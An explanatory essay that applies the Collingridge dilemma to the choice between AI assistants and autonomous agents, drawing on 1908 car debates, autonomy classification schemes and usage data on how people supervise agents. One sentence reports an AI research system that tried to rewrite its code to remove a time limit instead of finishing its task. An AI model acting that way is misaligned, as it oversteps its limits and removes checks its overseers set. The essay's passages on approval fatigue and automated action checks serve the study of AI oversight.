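# The Collingridge dilemma and the choice between AI assistants and autonomous agents

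## What the Collingridge dilemma says

The Collingridge dilemma is an argument about when people can steer a technology. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to justify changing it. By the time the effects are clear, change has become slow and expensive. David Collingridge, a researcher at the University of Aston in England, set out the argument in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Writers on technology policy have returned to it ever since, and many now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). It seems to fit, among other choices, the choice between favouring AI assistants, which leave decisions and actions to people, and favouring AI agents, which act on their own.

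According to Collingridge, avoiding a technology's harmful effects requires somebody to know that the technology has or will have those effects, and somebody to be able to change it. The environmental lawyer Edward Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, calls these conditions knowledge and control. Control here includes legal authority, administrative capacity and political support as well as technical skill. The two conditions tend to hold at different times. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote the key passage: early on, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to warrant control, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". The early lack of knowledge is the prediction horn of the dilemma, and the later difficulty of changing the technology is the control horn.

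Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, identify three assumptions behind the dilemma, about time, knowledge and who holds the power to act. They also note that Collingridge is not very specific about what counts as "early" and "late". This makes the argument harder to apply, because it gives no way to tell which stage a particular technology has reached.

### The motor car in 1908 and later

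Collingridge drew his examples mainly from nuclear power and from air and water pollution, but he also looked further back to the car. The car is the easiest case to follow because British politicians argued about it at length when the country had only about 60,000 cars.

On 29 July 1908 Lord Willoughby de Broke complained in the House of Lords about dust from cars. *Roads, and Those in Tring*, from the Tring Local History Museum, explains that roads then had a surface of loosely bound broken stone, which suited horses' hooves. Fast cars threw up clouds of dust from it. Two years earlier, a Royal Commission had reported that the dust was undoubtedly a nuisance. A market gardener at Brentford had told the Commission that it destroyed the value of his produce, according to the debate record of the UK Parliament (1908). Willoughby de Broke also worried about horse-breeding, and so about the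 supply of horses to the army.

The peers knew about the deaths as well as the dust. Willoughby de Broke had compiled newspaper reports for 1907 and counted 932 accidents, with 215 people killed. Another peer doubted the newspapers and wanted to be sure that the total left out trams and traction engines, but nobody in the chamber thought cars harmless. They had no means of foreseeing how much car use and road deaths would grow. Britain had some 8,000 cars in 1900 and 21 million by the end of the century, according to the Tring museum. In the United States, road deaths peaked in the 1970s at an average of more than 50,000 a year, according to *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* in Issues in Science and Technology.

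Members of Parliament also proposed restricting the design of cars. Nine days before the Lords debate, one member asked the government to warn manufacturers that after a certain day it would register no car capable of more than twenty miles an hour, according to the Commons record (UK Parliament, 1908). Another, Harold Cox, suggested banning from public roads any vehicle able to exceed fifteen. Neither idea became law. Either limit would have been fairly easy to impose on 60,000 cars, but much harder to impose on 21 million, after the country had arranged its homes, jobs and deliveries around fast cars.

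Even in 1908, though, cars were already becoming harder to regulate. Lord Montagu of Beaulieu, a keen motorist, warned the Lords that drastic legislation would affect a large number of workers and a large amount of capital. The industry was barely a decade old, but his warning illustrates the control side of the dilemma, that a technology is hard to change once much depends on it.

### Entrenchment and ignorance

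Collingridge uses the word "entrenchment" for what makes late control so difficult. The STEPS Centre's *Governing Nanomaterials and Other Emergent Technologies* says that material investments, infrastructure, institutional commitments and consumer habits build up around a technology. Other technologies also come to depend on it, and Liebert and Schmidt compare the result to a train on a track. The dust problem shows how this can happen even when everyone means well. Several peers favoured tarring or paving the roads, and Hampshire villages were already paying to do so. This was a sensible remedy for dust, but it also meant sinking more money into the motor car.

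Technologies can also become entrenched in less obvious ways. Genus and Stirling use energy planning to illustrate what Collingridge called the hedging circle. Planners forecast high growth in demand and build power stations in case it comes. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply and use more, so the forecast looks right, and the planners build again. Because they count only shortages as errors, expanding the existing system always looks safer than trying another. *Ensuring Responsible Outcomes from Technology* (2019) points out that entrenchment also gives the status quo an unfair advantage in arguments with those who want change.

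The prediction horn rests on a distinction between risk and ignorance. A person decides under risk when they can list the possible outcomes of a choice and attach a probability to each. The standard method is then to multiply the value v of each outcome by its probability p, add up the results (p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ) and take the option with the highest total. Montagu began such a calculation while speaking, by estimating how often accidents happened. He assumed that 60,000 cars and 40,000 motor cycles each ran 100 miles a week, which gives over 500 million miles a year, and compared that with about 1,000 accidents, or one per half million miles. He did not think this rate was unusual.

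Under ignorance, the list of possible outcomes is incomplete. Photochemical smog, the haze that forms from exhaust gases, was missing from every list in 1908 because the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit did not work out how cars cause it until the 1950s. Nobody could have given it a probability. Better traffic statistics would have improved the estimates for outcomes already on the list, but would not have added smog to it.

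Collingridge took from the philosopher Karl Popper the view that people should expect to be wrong, and Genus and Stirling report that he objected to probability-based methods because they fold ignorance into a single figure and so hide it. Users of these methods can reserve some probability for "something not on the list", but they must then put a value on an outcome that nobody can describe, and the total will depend on the value they choose.

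Collingridge recommends that decision-makers favor options whose mistakes come to light quickly and are easy to undo, rather than rely on better forecasts. He called this property corrigibility. The government's spokesman in the Lords wanted nearly the opposite. He defended delay in the hope that a new motor law, once passed, would be permanent and "not have to be tinkered with continually".

### Assistants and agents

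Suppose someone's washing machine breaks down and they ask an AI assistant for help. The assistant compares machines that fit the space and budget, and drafts an e-mail asking the landlord to share the cost. The person reads the comparison, picks a machine, pays for it and sends the e-mail. An agent instead gets a single instruction to replace the machine for under £500. It searches the shops, orders a machine with a stored card, writes to the landlord and books the delivery, and the person may see none of this until the receipt arrives.

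Suppose the software misreads the width of the gap under the counter. An assistant would suggest the wrong washing machine, which the person may or may not notice before buying it, while an agent would order the machine and have it shipped. *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025) argues more generally that once agents can use e-mail and shopping sites, departures from what people intended have tangible consequences. Real products sit at many levels of autonomy between these two, but the difference that matters here is whether a person decides and acts, or hands over a goal and lets the system carry it out.

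The same AI model can power either design, so the choice between them is mostly about how much to hand over. The effects of handing over a great deal are hard to predict from a trial with a few households, because they depend on what happens when most people do it: whether anyone still checks the orders, who pays for the mistakes, and what sellers do once their customers are programs. By the time these effects are known, shops may have rebuilt their websites for software buyers and firms may have let go the staff who checked the orders. The choice therefore looks like a case of the dilemma. It also fits Collingridge's thinking. On Genus and Stirling's reading, he saw the selection among young technologies as a choice for society to make, and he wanted several options kept open so that nobody had to rely on one.

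Writers on AI governance already use the argument, though mostly about AI as a whole. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) uses it as a guide to when to act. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) links it to the "pacing problem", the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technical change, and notes that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) cautions that Collingridge did not think the dilemma was insurmountable, a point that is often lost when the dilemma is quoted.

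### Does it hold generally?

The dilemma fails as a universal law, and in more than one way. Leaded petrol is an awkward case for the claim that a technology's harms are hard to predict early on. The BBC's *Why did we use leaded petrol for so long?* reports that when General Motors first proposed adding lead to fuel, about a century ago, alarmed scientists urged the US government to investigate. The European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* recounts that Yandell Henderson, a professor of physiology at Yale, called lead as serious a menace to public health as infectious disease and foresaw that the poisoning would creep up gradually. This specific and correct warning came before the fuel was entrenched, but it did not lead to control, and the United States settled on leaded petrol in 1925.

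Parson cites a rival explanation that fits this case better, from work by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters on fisheries. When the safe level of exploitation is uncertain and exceeding it is profitable, political pressure leads people to interpret the uncertainty optimistically. On this view, knowing more early on may change little, because the problem is how people with a stake in the outcome use uncertainty.

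Other cases turned out better than the dilemma suggests. Parson mainly argues that knowledge and control each vary from case to case, so the tension between them is severe in some cases and mild in others. Drawing on past experience, mostly with environmental and safety risks, he identifies three kinds of risk that societies managed fairly well and three that they found hard to manage.

| Kind of risk | Knowledge | Control | Parson's examples |
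|---|---|---|---|
| Managed well: new technology, familiar mechanism | Good, because harm travels through known flows of material and energy | Regulation lags, then catches up | Combustion pollutants, production wastes |
| Managed well: precaution built into the system | Weak, because serious failures are rare and complex | Strong | Civil aviation, nuclear power |
| Managed well, perhaps: extreme risks from research itself | Very weak | Strong, through funding and moratoria | Recombinant DNA, altered flu viruses, particle colliders |
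| Hard: newly discovered mechanism of harm | Weak and disputed at first | Weak, because the product is already in wide use | Smog, ozone depletion |
| Hard: effects that depend on social and political reactions | Weak until behaviour has adjusted | Weak, because control shifts from the technology to its users | Smartphones and social media, climate engineering |
| Hard: weakly defined technologies | Weak, because one name covers many mechanisms | Weak, because rules miss their target or are easy to evade | Synthetic biology, nanotechnology, AI |

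Collingridge thought nuclear power showed his dilemma most strongly, but Parson counts it a success on safety. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 has a projected death toll of zero. At Fukushima in 2011, the projected radiation deaths among the public round to zero, although the evacuation killed roughly fifty ill and elderly people. Chernobyl killed about thirty-five people soon after the accident, and projections put the eventual cancer deaths near 4,000. Parson compares these figures with an estimated 13,200 deaths from coal-fired power in the United States in 2010 alone.

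Both industries achieved this through strong control, which made up for their limited ability to predict failures. Engineers added redundant layers of protection in equipment, procedures and training. The risk was concentrated in a small number of plants with technically competent operators, and a possible accident was dreadful enough that hardly anyone opposed strict control in principle. Civil aviation has many more sites, but its designs are highly standardised, and its crews and investigators track small failures closely. In *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars*, Stilgoe cites the sociologist Charles Perrow, who was generally pessimistic about complex systems but thought no other high-risk system was as well placed as aviation to pursue safety.

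Parson acknowledges that a few decades without disaster prove little about rare catastrophes, and that nuclear waste and the diversion of material to weapons remain open problems. Collingridge, as Genus and Stirling present him, objected to nuclear power because its long lead times, huge units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure make a mistaken decision expensive to reverse. A low death toll does not answer that objection, because a safe technology can still be very hard to abandon.

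### Which kinds AI agents resemble

AI agents fall mostly among the hard kinds, but many of the harms they can do are familiar, which makes part of the problem easier. A wrong purchase, a deleted file or a leaked address is the same harm whoever causes it, and existing law covers all three. *Architecture Without an Architect?* observes that AI mostly accelerates and transforms activities that already fall under traditional jurisdictions. To this extent, an agent is a new technology with familiar mechanisms, and the prediction horn of the dilemma barely applies.

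Protective layers like aviation's are harder to build for agents. A few companies train the most capable models, which gives regulators some of the concentration that helped with nuclear plants, but anyone can connect a model to their own inbox and bank account. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists other obstacles: agents work at superhuman speed and scale, they interact with other agents, people understand little of how they reach decisions, and emergency switches and rollbacks may fail, especially where an action is irreversible. It also notes that even where oversight remains possible, it can be expensive and can undermine agents' purpose, which is to operate on their own. Safety is part of what an airline passenger pays for, whereas someone who buys an agent is paying not to be involved, so each approval step takes away some of what they paid for. An assistant has an approval step built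 in, which makes it more like aviation, at least as long as the person reads what they approve.

AI agents most closely match the category of risks that depend on social and political reactions. Parson expects these risks where an innovation creates a general capability with many uses, and especially where it creates a familiar temptation, such as accepting later harm for an immediate gain, or seeking an advantage for one firm that leaves everyone worse off once all firms copy it. Delegating to agents has both features. A company that removes human checks saves money this quarter, and its competitors then feel they have to do the same. There are also hints of risks from newly discovered mechanisms. *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* describes an AI research system that, given a strict time limit, tried to rewrite the code to remove the limit instead of finishing the task.

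These are only resemblances. Parson's six kinds overlap, he does not offer them as a strict taxonomy, and he drew them up years before companies sold agents built on language models. Still, on this comparison, the dilemma applies more strongly to agents than to technology in general. The approval problem makes agents harder to control, and the dependence on other people's behaviour makes their effects harder to predict.

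Parson had already listed AI as a weakly defined technology, and "agent" is probably a looser word than "AI". He warns that attempts to control such technologies tend to cover too much or too little, as when researchers easily got around clumsy bans on cloning. *Architecture Without an Architect?* discusses the work of Maas, who for similar reasons is sceptical about banning AI techniques and proposes looking at capabilities instead. People now use "agent" both for a program that sorts e-mail into folders and for one that runs a company's purchasing. A rule against agents could stop the e-mail sorter, while the seller of the purchasing program could avoid the rule by calling it an assistant.

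## Deciding what counts as an assistant and what counts as an agent

Anyone who wants to favour assistants over agents needs a test that does not depend on what sellers call their products. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet that carries out tasks on websites by itself. Many websites post instructions telling automated visitors which pages to leave alone. Perplexity argues that its software may ignore them, because AI assistants "work just like a human assistant". Yet *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which documented 30 prominent products, gave Comet its highest rating for autonomy.

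Two schemes from 2025 offer better tests. One classifies a system by what its user still does, and the other by what the system can do.

### What the user still does

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a system is designed to operate without its user's involvement. It separates autonomy from capability, since a developer can make a highly capable system stop and ask the user, and from agency, which depends partly on the tools a system has. A program that runs calculations unsupervised all day, with a calculator as its only tool, has high autonomy and low agency.

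Their five levels are named after the user's role. They illustrate each level with the same model, the same tools and the same request to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022.

1. Operator. The user plans the work and the system helps when called. It might suggest search terms or summarise a report that the user has opened. It takes no action that the user has not requested or approved.
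2. Collaborator. The user and the system plan together and work in parallel. The user can edit the system's plan, keep the data analysis for themselves, and take over the system's share at any point.
3. Consultant. The system plans and does most of the work, and consults the user about preferences and expertise. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over.
4. Approver. The system turns to the user only when something blocks it, such as a login screen, or when a consequential action needs approval. The user can say beforehand which actions those are.
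5. Observer. The system does everything. The user can read its activity logs and press an emergency off switch.

Staufer and colleagues have adopted the scheme for their index, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses it to help companies classify the risk of agents they build for their own use.

Its weak point is measurement. Feng and colleagues propose running a system alone on a set of tasks, then adding more and more help from a user until its success rate passes a chosen threshold. The amount of help it needs determines its level. However, a careless system that never asks for anything might fail alone and pass only with a lot of help, so it would be rated less autonomous than it is.

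### What the system can do

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades AI agents from 0 to 5 on each of four properties. Autonomy is how far a system can act without outside direction, and efficacy is how much it can affect an environment. Goal complexity is how intricate its goals can be, and generality is how many kinds of task it can handle. In the paper's definitions, the "principal" is usually the person or people who direct the system.

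| Grade | Autonomy (A) | Efficacy (E) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Observes only | No goal | No task |
| 1 | One automated task | Limited effects in a simulation | One goal, pursued directly | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | A range of tasks, with the principal ready to take over | Limited effects through people, or intermediate ones in a simulation | One goal, through a longer sequence of actions | A family of related tasks |
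| 3 | Most tasks, with the principal's input on critical decisions | Limited physical effects, intermediate ones through people, or comprehensive ones in a simulation | Several subgoals, pursued fairly directly | Several different domains |
| 4 | All tasks in certain circumstances | Intermediate physical effects, or comprehensive ones through people | Many subgoals to balance and put in order | Most human cognitive domains |
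| 5 | All tasks, without oversight | Comprehensive physical effects | Goals of its own, without limit | All human cognitive tasks |

The result is a profile of each system, which avoids ranking unlike systems on a single scale. A Waymo driverless car scores higher than the chatbot ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy (A.4 versus A.2) but lower on generality (G.2 versus G.3).

The efficacy scale covers simulated environments, physical ones, and "mediated" ones, where a system affects the outside world only through people. A payment made by software fits none of these, because the money is real, no person passes the instruction on and nothing physical moves. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet E.3 when equipped with tools, reasoning that it worked mainly through people but could also act more directly through a computer. E.4 seems more accurate for an agent that holds a bank card.

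### Six systems under both schemes

Four of the six systems below are familiar: a chat assistant without tools, code completion (which suggests the next lines as a programmer types), a coding agent with its approval requests switched on, and the same agent with them switched off. The fifth, OpenClaw, is a personal agent that its owner leaves running. According to United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine*, it reads a checklist every 30 minutes by default, decides whether anything needs doing, and either messages its owner or confirms that all is well. Incoming messages and timers can also trigger it. The last system is a model that its developer has trained only to answer questions.

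Staufer and colleagues place ordinary chat at level 1. Most of the other grades are judgements based on the published definitions, and another grader might set several of them one step higher or lower. For a fair comparison, the chat assistant, both versions of the coding agent and OpenClaw run on the same current model.

| System | User's role | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | Verdict |
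|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant, no tools | 1, operator | A.2 | E.2 | GC.4 | G.4 | Assistant |
| Code completion | 1, operator | A.1 | E.2 | GC.1 | G.2 | Assistant |
| Coding agent that asks before each action | 2, collaborator | A.2 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.4 | Assistant, while the user reads the requests |
| Same coding agent, approvals off | 3–4, consultant or approver | A.3 | E.3–E.4 | GC.4 | G.4 | Agent |
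| OpenClaw, default settings | 4–5, approver or observer | A.4 | E.3–E.4 | GC.4 | G.4 | Agent |
| Question-answering model | 1, operator | A.1 | E.2 | GC.1 | G.4 | Assistant |

Goal complexity and generality do little to distinguish assistants from agents. The chat assistant and OpenClaw have the same grades on both, because those grades mostly reflect the model. The two systems differ in autonomy and efficacy, which depend much more on the product around the model. A rule that applied only to the most capable models would therefore cover many assistants but exclude agents built on weaker models.

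The coding agent goes from assistant to agent when its user turns approvals off. Even then it does not quite reach level 5, at least if it behaves like Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which still stops to ask its user questions, most often to offer a choice between approaches. OpenClaw's classification also depends on a setting. One user's guide, *OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot)*, describes a version that by default ran commands without approval and with the same permissions as its owner's account, but that owners could set to ask every time.

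The question-answering model is the furthest from an agent. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) notes that people do not usually count systems as agents if they only predict or classify, and gives the example of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. The model still gets an E.2 because people act on its answers. A programmer could also turn it into a makeshift agent with a short program that asks it for the next command, runs the command, reports the result and asks again. How well this would work depends on the model's training, but leaving out the tools does not prevent this.

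### Who can move a system across the line

Whether a model works as an assistant or an agent depends on its training, tools, permissions and users' habits. Different people control each of these.

The model's developer controls training. Anthropic, for instance, trains its Claude models to ask for clarification when a task is ambiguous, which keeps the user more involved. Customers can retrain a model only if its developer releases it or offers retraining as a service.

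The company that builds the product chooses most of the tools and the default permissions. OpenAI makes both ChatGPT Agent and the model it runs on. HubSpot, which sells business software, builds its agents on OpenAI's models and leaves much of the set-up to its customers. Staufer and colleagues point out that neither HubSpot nor the customer can fully see what the other has contributed. They place the user of such a product at levels 1 to 3 while setting up an agent. They place the agent at level 5 once it is running and a change in a database can trigger it.

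Customers control permissions within the limits the product allows. A company's administrators can fix Claude Code's default approval setting for all staff. The owner of an OpenClaw agent has more freedom. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* describes giving one agent access to a calendar and another access only to product documents. The owner can also replace the underlying model, including with one that runs on their own computer. Habits also depend on the customer, and a company can influence its staff's habits through training and workload.

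A regulator changes these layers indirectly, by placing duties on the people who control them. Training is probably the easiest to reach, since nearly all the products in the index depend on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini. A regulator could also require products to have approvals switched on by default. Habits are the hardest to reach, because a law that requires a clerk to approve every payment cannot make the clerk read what they approve.

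### Whether people use their approvals

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise agents, using two datasets from late 2025 and early 2026. One came from Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions. The other was a sample of 998,481 tool calls, such as running a command or sending a message, by agents that other firms had built on Claude. Anthropic could not link these calls into sessions. The researchers had Claude classify the conversations instead of reading them, to protect privacy.

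Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions turned off approvals entirely in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping. Anthropic takes this to mean that people move from checking each step to watching and stepping in when needed.

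That is plausible, but the figures could have other explanations. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it, and may have trusted it more from the start. The interruption rate also does not show whether anyone was watching during the other 91% of turns.

Among the other firms' agents, 73% of tool calls appeared to have some human involvement. The share fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for highly complex ones. Anthropic treats these estimates as upper bounds because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none, but some firms may also review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it. The study covers only one company's models, and software engineering accounts for nearly half the tool calls. Programmers can test code before they use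 it, so people may supervise agents differently in law or medicine.

The study also dates from when Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, from 14 August, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in a mode where a separate program checks each action and blocks those it classifies as risky. People who had never changed the setting thus went from using something close to an assistant to using an agent without choosing to.

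Anthropic defends the change with evidence that people approve requests without reading them. Users accepted 97% of requests to carry out an action, but most of those requests were probably harmless, so this figure alone proves little. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

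Anthropic sells the product and had an interest in this result. The testers worked in a test environment, with none of their own files at risk. But low stakes do not explain why refusals fell as sessions went on, which looks more like fatigue. The experiment also shows that greater autonomy can reduce risk, since replacing an inattentive person with a good automated check may make a system safer.

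People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. When Claude Code presented a plan for a whole task, users rejected it 39% of the time. Some of them surely wanted a different approach, but they had to read the plan to know that.

### Names and rules that miss their target

Product names are a poor guide to autonomy. Feng and colleagues place Microsoft Copilot at level 1 and GitHub Copilot Agent at level 3. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues write in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that people use "agent" even for systems that answer a single prompt. Researchers also define the same terms differently. A "consultant" is an AI system with fairly low autonomy on the scale by Morris and colleagues, as described in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), but Feng and colleagues use the word for the user of a system at the middle level. Morris and colleagues also reserve "agent"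 for full autonomy, which would exclude most products now sold as agents.

A rule that avoids these names can still cover too much. Mitchell and colleagues, who oppose building fully autonomous agents, rank systems by how much the model controls the program. At their top level, the model creates and runs new code. Read literally, that level includes a coding agent that asks permission before every action, and even a chat assistant that writes a few lines of code to draw a chart. Elsewhere they limit the category to code that goes "beyond predefined constraints", which helps, but somebody then has to decide which constraints count. The ranking also misses some worrying systems. An agent that pays bills through a fixed set of tools never writes code, so it stays below the top level even if nobody approves the payments.

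Narrow rules are easy to design around. Staufer and colleagues' index included only systems that could make at least three tool calls on their own. This works well for choosing what to study, but if it were a legal threshold, a company could have its product pause after the second call. Adding a single approval step can also get a product around a rule. Feng and colleagues compare a level 5 system that can earn money on its own with a level 4 system that needs one simple approval to do the same, and conclude that the risks are similar.

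A rule would be harder to avoid if it named actions instead of types of product. For example, it could require a person to approve every payment above £100. The agent replacing a washing machine could still compare models and write to the landlord, but it would need approval before making the purchase. A program that sorts e-mail into folders would be unaffected, and the seller of a purchasing agent could not avoid the rule by calling it an assistant. Regulators would still have to choose which actions to list, and keep the list short enough that people read the approval requests.

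## Judging how hard each design is to change now

The control horn of the dilemma depends on what people would lose by changing course, which heavy use alone doesn't show. A million people can try a program and drop it the next month without losing anything, while a firm that has replaced its accounts clerks with a program needs that program. Figures about agents therefore need to be sorted by whether they measure how much people use agents (popularity) or what people would lose by stopping (dependence), since only dependence counts as entrenchment.

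Most published figures measure popularity, and they vary widely between layers of the industry, from the models to research inside AI companies.

### Model training

The same model can power either design, so training a model doesn't commit a developer to either one. The June edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, provides some evidence of this (Anthropic, 2026). A classifier scored how much Claude decided for itself in each conversation, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Among conversations on Sonnet, one of Anthropic's classes of model, those in Claude Code scored 0.26 points higher than those in Anthropic's other apps. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model.

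Models also do not stay in the lead for long. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single capabilities index. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index in mid-September 2026 with 166 points. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that eight weeks later Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 held the record with 174. A developer that wanted its models to consult people more often would not have to wait long to try this in a new model.

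The developer would probably keep most of its present training. Practice at using tools and finishing long tasks makes a model a better agent, but also better at drafting a spreadsheet for someone to check. The developer would change how readily the model stops to ask.

### Products

OpenAI sells both designs. ChatGPT is mainly for conversation, and Codex is an agent for programming and, increasingly, other office work. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) compared the use of the two up to 11 June 2026. They all work for OpenAI or under contract to it, which gave them access to data that outsiders lack.

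| Group | Share of active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output |
|---|---|---|
| People with personal accounts | Under 1% in 28 days | 16.5% |
| People with business accounts | 17.3% in 28 days | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | Almost all, each week | 99.8% |

The first column shows that hardly anyone with a personal account had taken up the agent. The second column shows a larger share because it counts tokens, the small units of text that a model produces. An agent generates a lot of text that nobody reads as it writes code, runs it and tries again. These figures imply that a personal user of Codex generated at least 20 times as much text with it as the average personal user did with ChatGPT. The token share therefore measures how much work the machine did, and overstates how many decisions people handed over.

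The two products also overlap, since some people chat with the agent and others give the assistant tasks to carry out. Johnston and colleagues found that about 60% of exchanges in Codex used an outside tool, as did 22% of those in ChatGPT.

The number of people using Codex each week rose more than fivefold between January and June 2026. This shows popularity, but it is recent, and new users can presumably still remember how they worked without an agent.

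Anthropic comes closer to measuring delegation itself. It calls a conversation "automated" if the user hands over a task outright or only sends back corrections, and "augmented" if the user works on the task with Claude, checks their own work or tries to learn something. The June edition compares products instead of giving one overall share of automated use. Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher for autonomy than chat and Cowork taken together. The gap would probably be wider if Cowork were left out, since it can also work unsupervised for hours.

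About two thirds of that gap arose because people delegated more of the same kinds of task. Blog posts are the clearest example. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, but only a single prompt in Claude Code. This is a difference in habit and hardly shows dependence, since anyone who delegates a whole post today could write the next one in 13 rounds.

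Habits have not all moved in one direction either. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) found that by February augmented use had risen slightly on its chat site, while automated use had fallen sharply in traffic through its API, the interface that lets other software call the model. Part of that fall may come from how use was classified, because Claude Code's fast-growing traffic passes through the API and splits each job into small calls that are labelled separately. People who had used Claude for at least six months were also less likely than newer users to hand over a task outright. In Claude Code, by contrast, Anthropic found that experienced users turned off approvals more often. Self-selection could explain either result, but together they count against the idea that all users delegate more over time.

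Revenue would be a better test, since people are less willing to pay for things they do not need, but the companies sell both designs in the same subscriptions. OpenAI's personal plans cover ChatGPT and Codex, and ordinary Claude subscriptions include Claude Code. Income from these plans is therefore little evidence of how much customers would pay for the agent alone. Even a separate figure would show only that customers will pay present prices, not how hard it would be for them to stop using the agent.

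### Business customers

Businesses have moved further toward agents than individuals have, and some have begun to adopt ways of working that would be awkward to abandon. Johnston and colleagues report that 26.6% of Codex users use "skills", which are saved instructions for complex procedures that colleagues can share. More than 10% run three or more agents at once at some point each week. Someone who runs three agents supervises the work instead of doing it, and might handle only a third as many tasks at once after going back to an assistant. Skills are less of an obstacle to going back, because they are plain descriptions of how to do a job, and a person could follow many of them.

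Software that calls a model automatically is harder to change. Anthropic's March edition identifies two uses of its API whose shares at least doubled in three months. One was sales work, such as researching potential customers and drafting e-mails to them, and the other was monitoring markets and proposing trades. No employee takes part in the exchange with the model in such systems, so to switch to assistants the firm would have to create a job for someone to read the drafts, or perhaps refill one it used to have.

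The most important question at this layer is whether firms are cutting those jobs, and the evidence is indirect. Johnston and colleagues cite Chen and others' study of job advertisements, which found that employers wanted fewer people, with fewer skills, in occupations that AI can automate, and more people in occupations where staff work alongside it. The study covers generative AI in general, so it can't separate the effects of agents from those of assistants. It does suggest that the two designs leave firms in different positions, because a firm that used AI alongside its staff still has those staff.

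Lost skill would have a similar effect. The June edition of the Economic Index linked a survey of about 9,700 Claude users to their usage records, and those who delegated most said they were learning as much as everyone else. Anthropic admits that these are self-assessments and that people can lose skills without noticing. Nobody in the survey was tested on doing the job without Claude, the way pilots are tested on manual flying in a simulator.

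Most firms, however, have barely reorganised anything. Johnston and colleagues argue that if adoption depended only on what a model can do, people would use it in much the same way wherever it was available. The large gaps between their three groups suggest that adoption also depends on access to files, managers' expectations and having somebody to review the work. They also cite a field experiment by Dillon and others, which gave employees an AI tool built into their e-mail, meetings and documents. The tool saved individuals time, particularly on e-mail, but there was little sign that it changed which tasks they did. It was closer to an assistant than to an autonomous agent, and on this evidence a firm could remove it and lose only the time saved.

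Until August 2025, OpenAI's average employee used its agent, Codex, for less than 10% of their tokens, according to the company's *How agents are transforming work* (2026). By June 2026 the figure was over 85%. Engineers switched first and gradually. Lawyers, recruiters and finance staff still worked mainly with assistants until around April 2026, then switched much faster. OpenAI's staff had unlimited use, expert colleagues and an employer that makes the product, so ten months is probably near the fastest that a large organisation can make this change.

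### Computing capacity

Agents need far more computing than assistants do because they keep working when nobody is typing. Epoch AI's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6 times. The estimate is based on chip sales and an index of how well chips run models. Each unit of raw computing power therefore supports almost 1.8 times as much agent work as it did a year earlier.

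These figures show how many agents the world could run, not how popular agents are or how much people depend on them. The same processor can answer a question in ChatGPT one minute and run an agent the next, so the chips are not tied to either design.

The money spent on AI hardware is more committed to agents than the chips themselves are. AI companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on chips and data centres, and Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, describe this spending as a bet that the hardware will run agents able to do people's work. They used forecasts of how much high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component, manufacturers will ship between 2025 and 2027 to estimate that the computing power produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. At the higher estimates,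 the agents would work more hours in total than all the knowledge workers in the United States.

Assistants could hardly fill that capacity, because people can read only so much. A decisive turn towards assistants would leave data centre owners with too few paying customers, so they and their lenders have a strong reason to oppose it. Lord Montagu made the same point in 1908 about the smaller sums invested in motor cars.

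For now, economic pressure may instead favour assistants. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* argues that if demand keeps growing as it has, a compute shortage is likely soon, above all for the long tasks that agents perform. Prices for the best models would rise and everyday users would shift to smaller ones. The expense would discourage the use of agents even without new rules, but Epoch also expects efficiency to improve quickly, so the effect might not last.

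### The AI companies' own research

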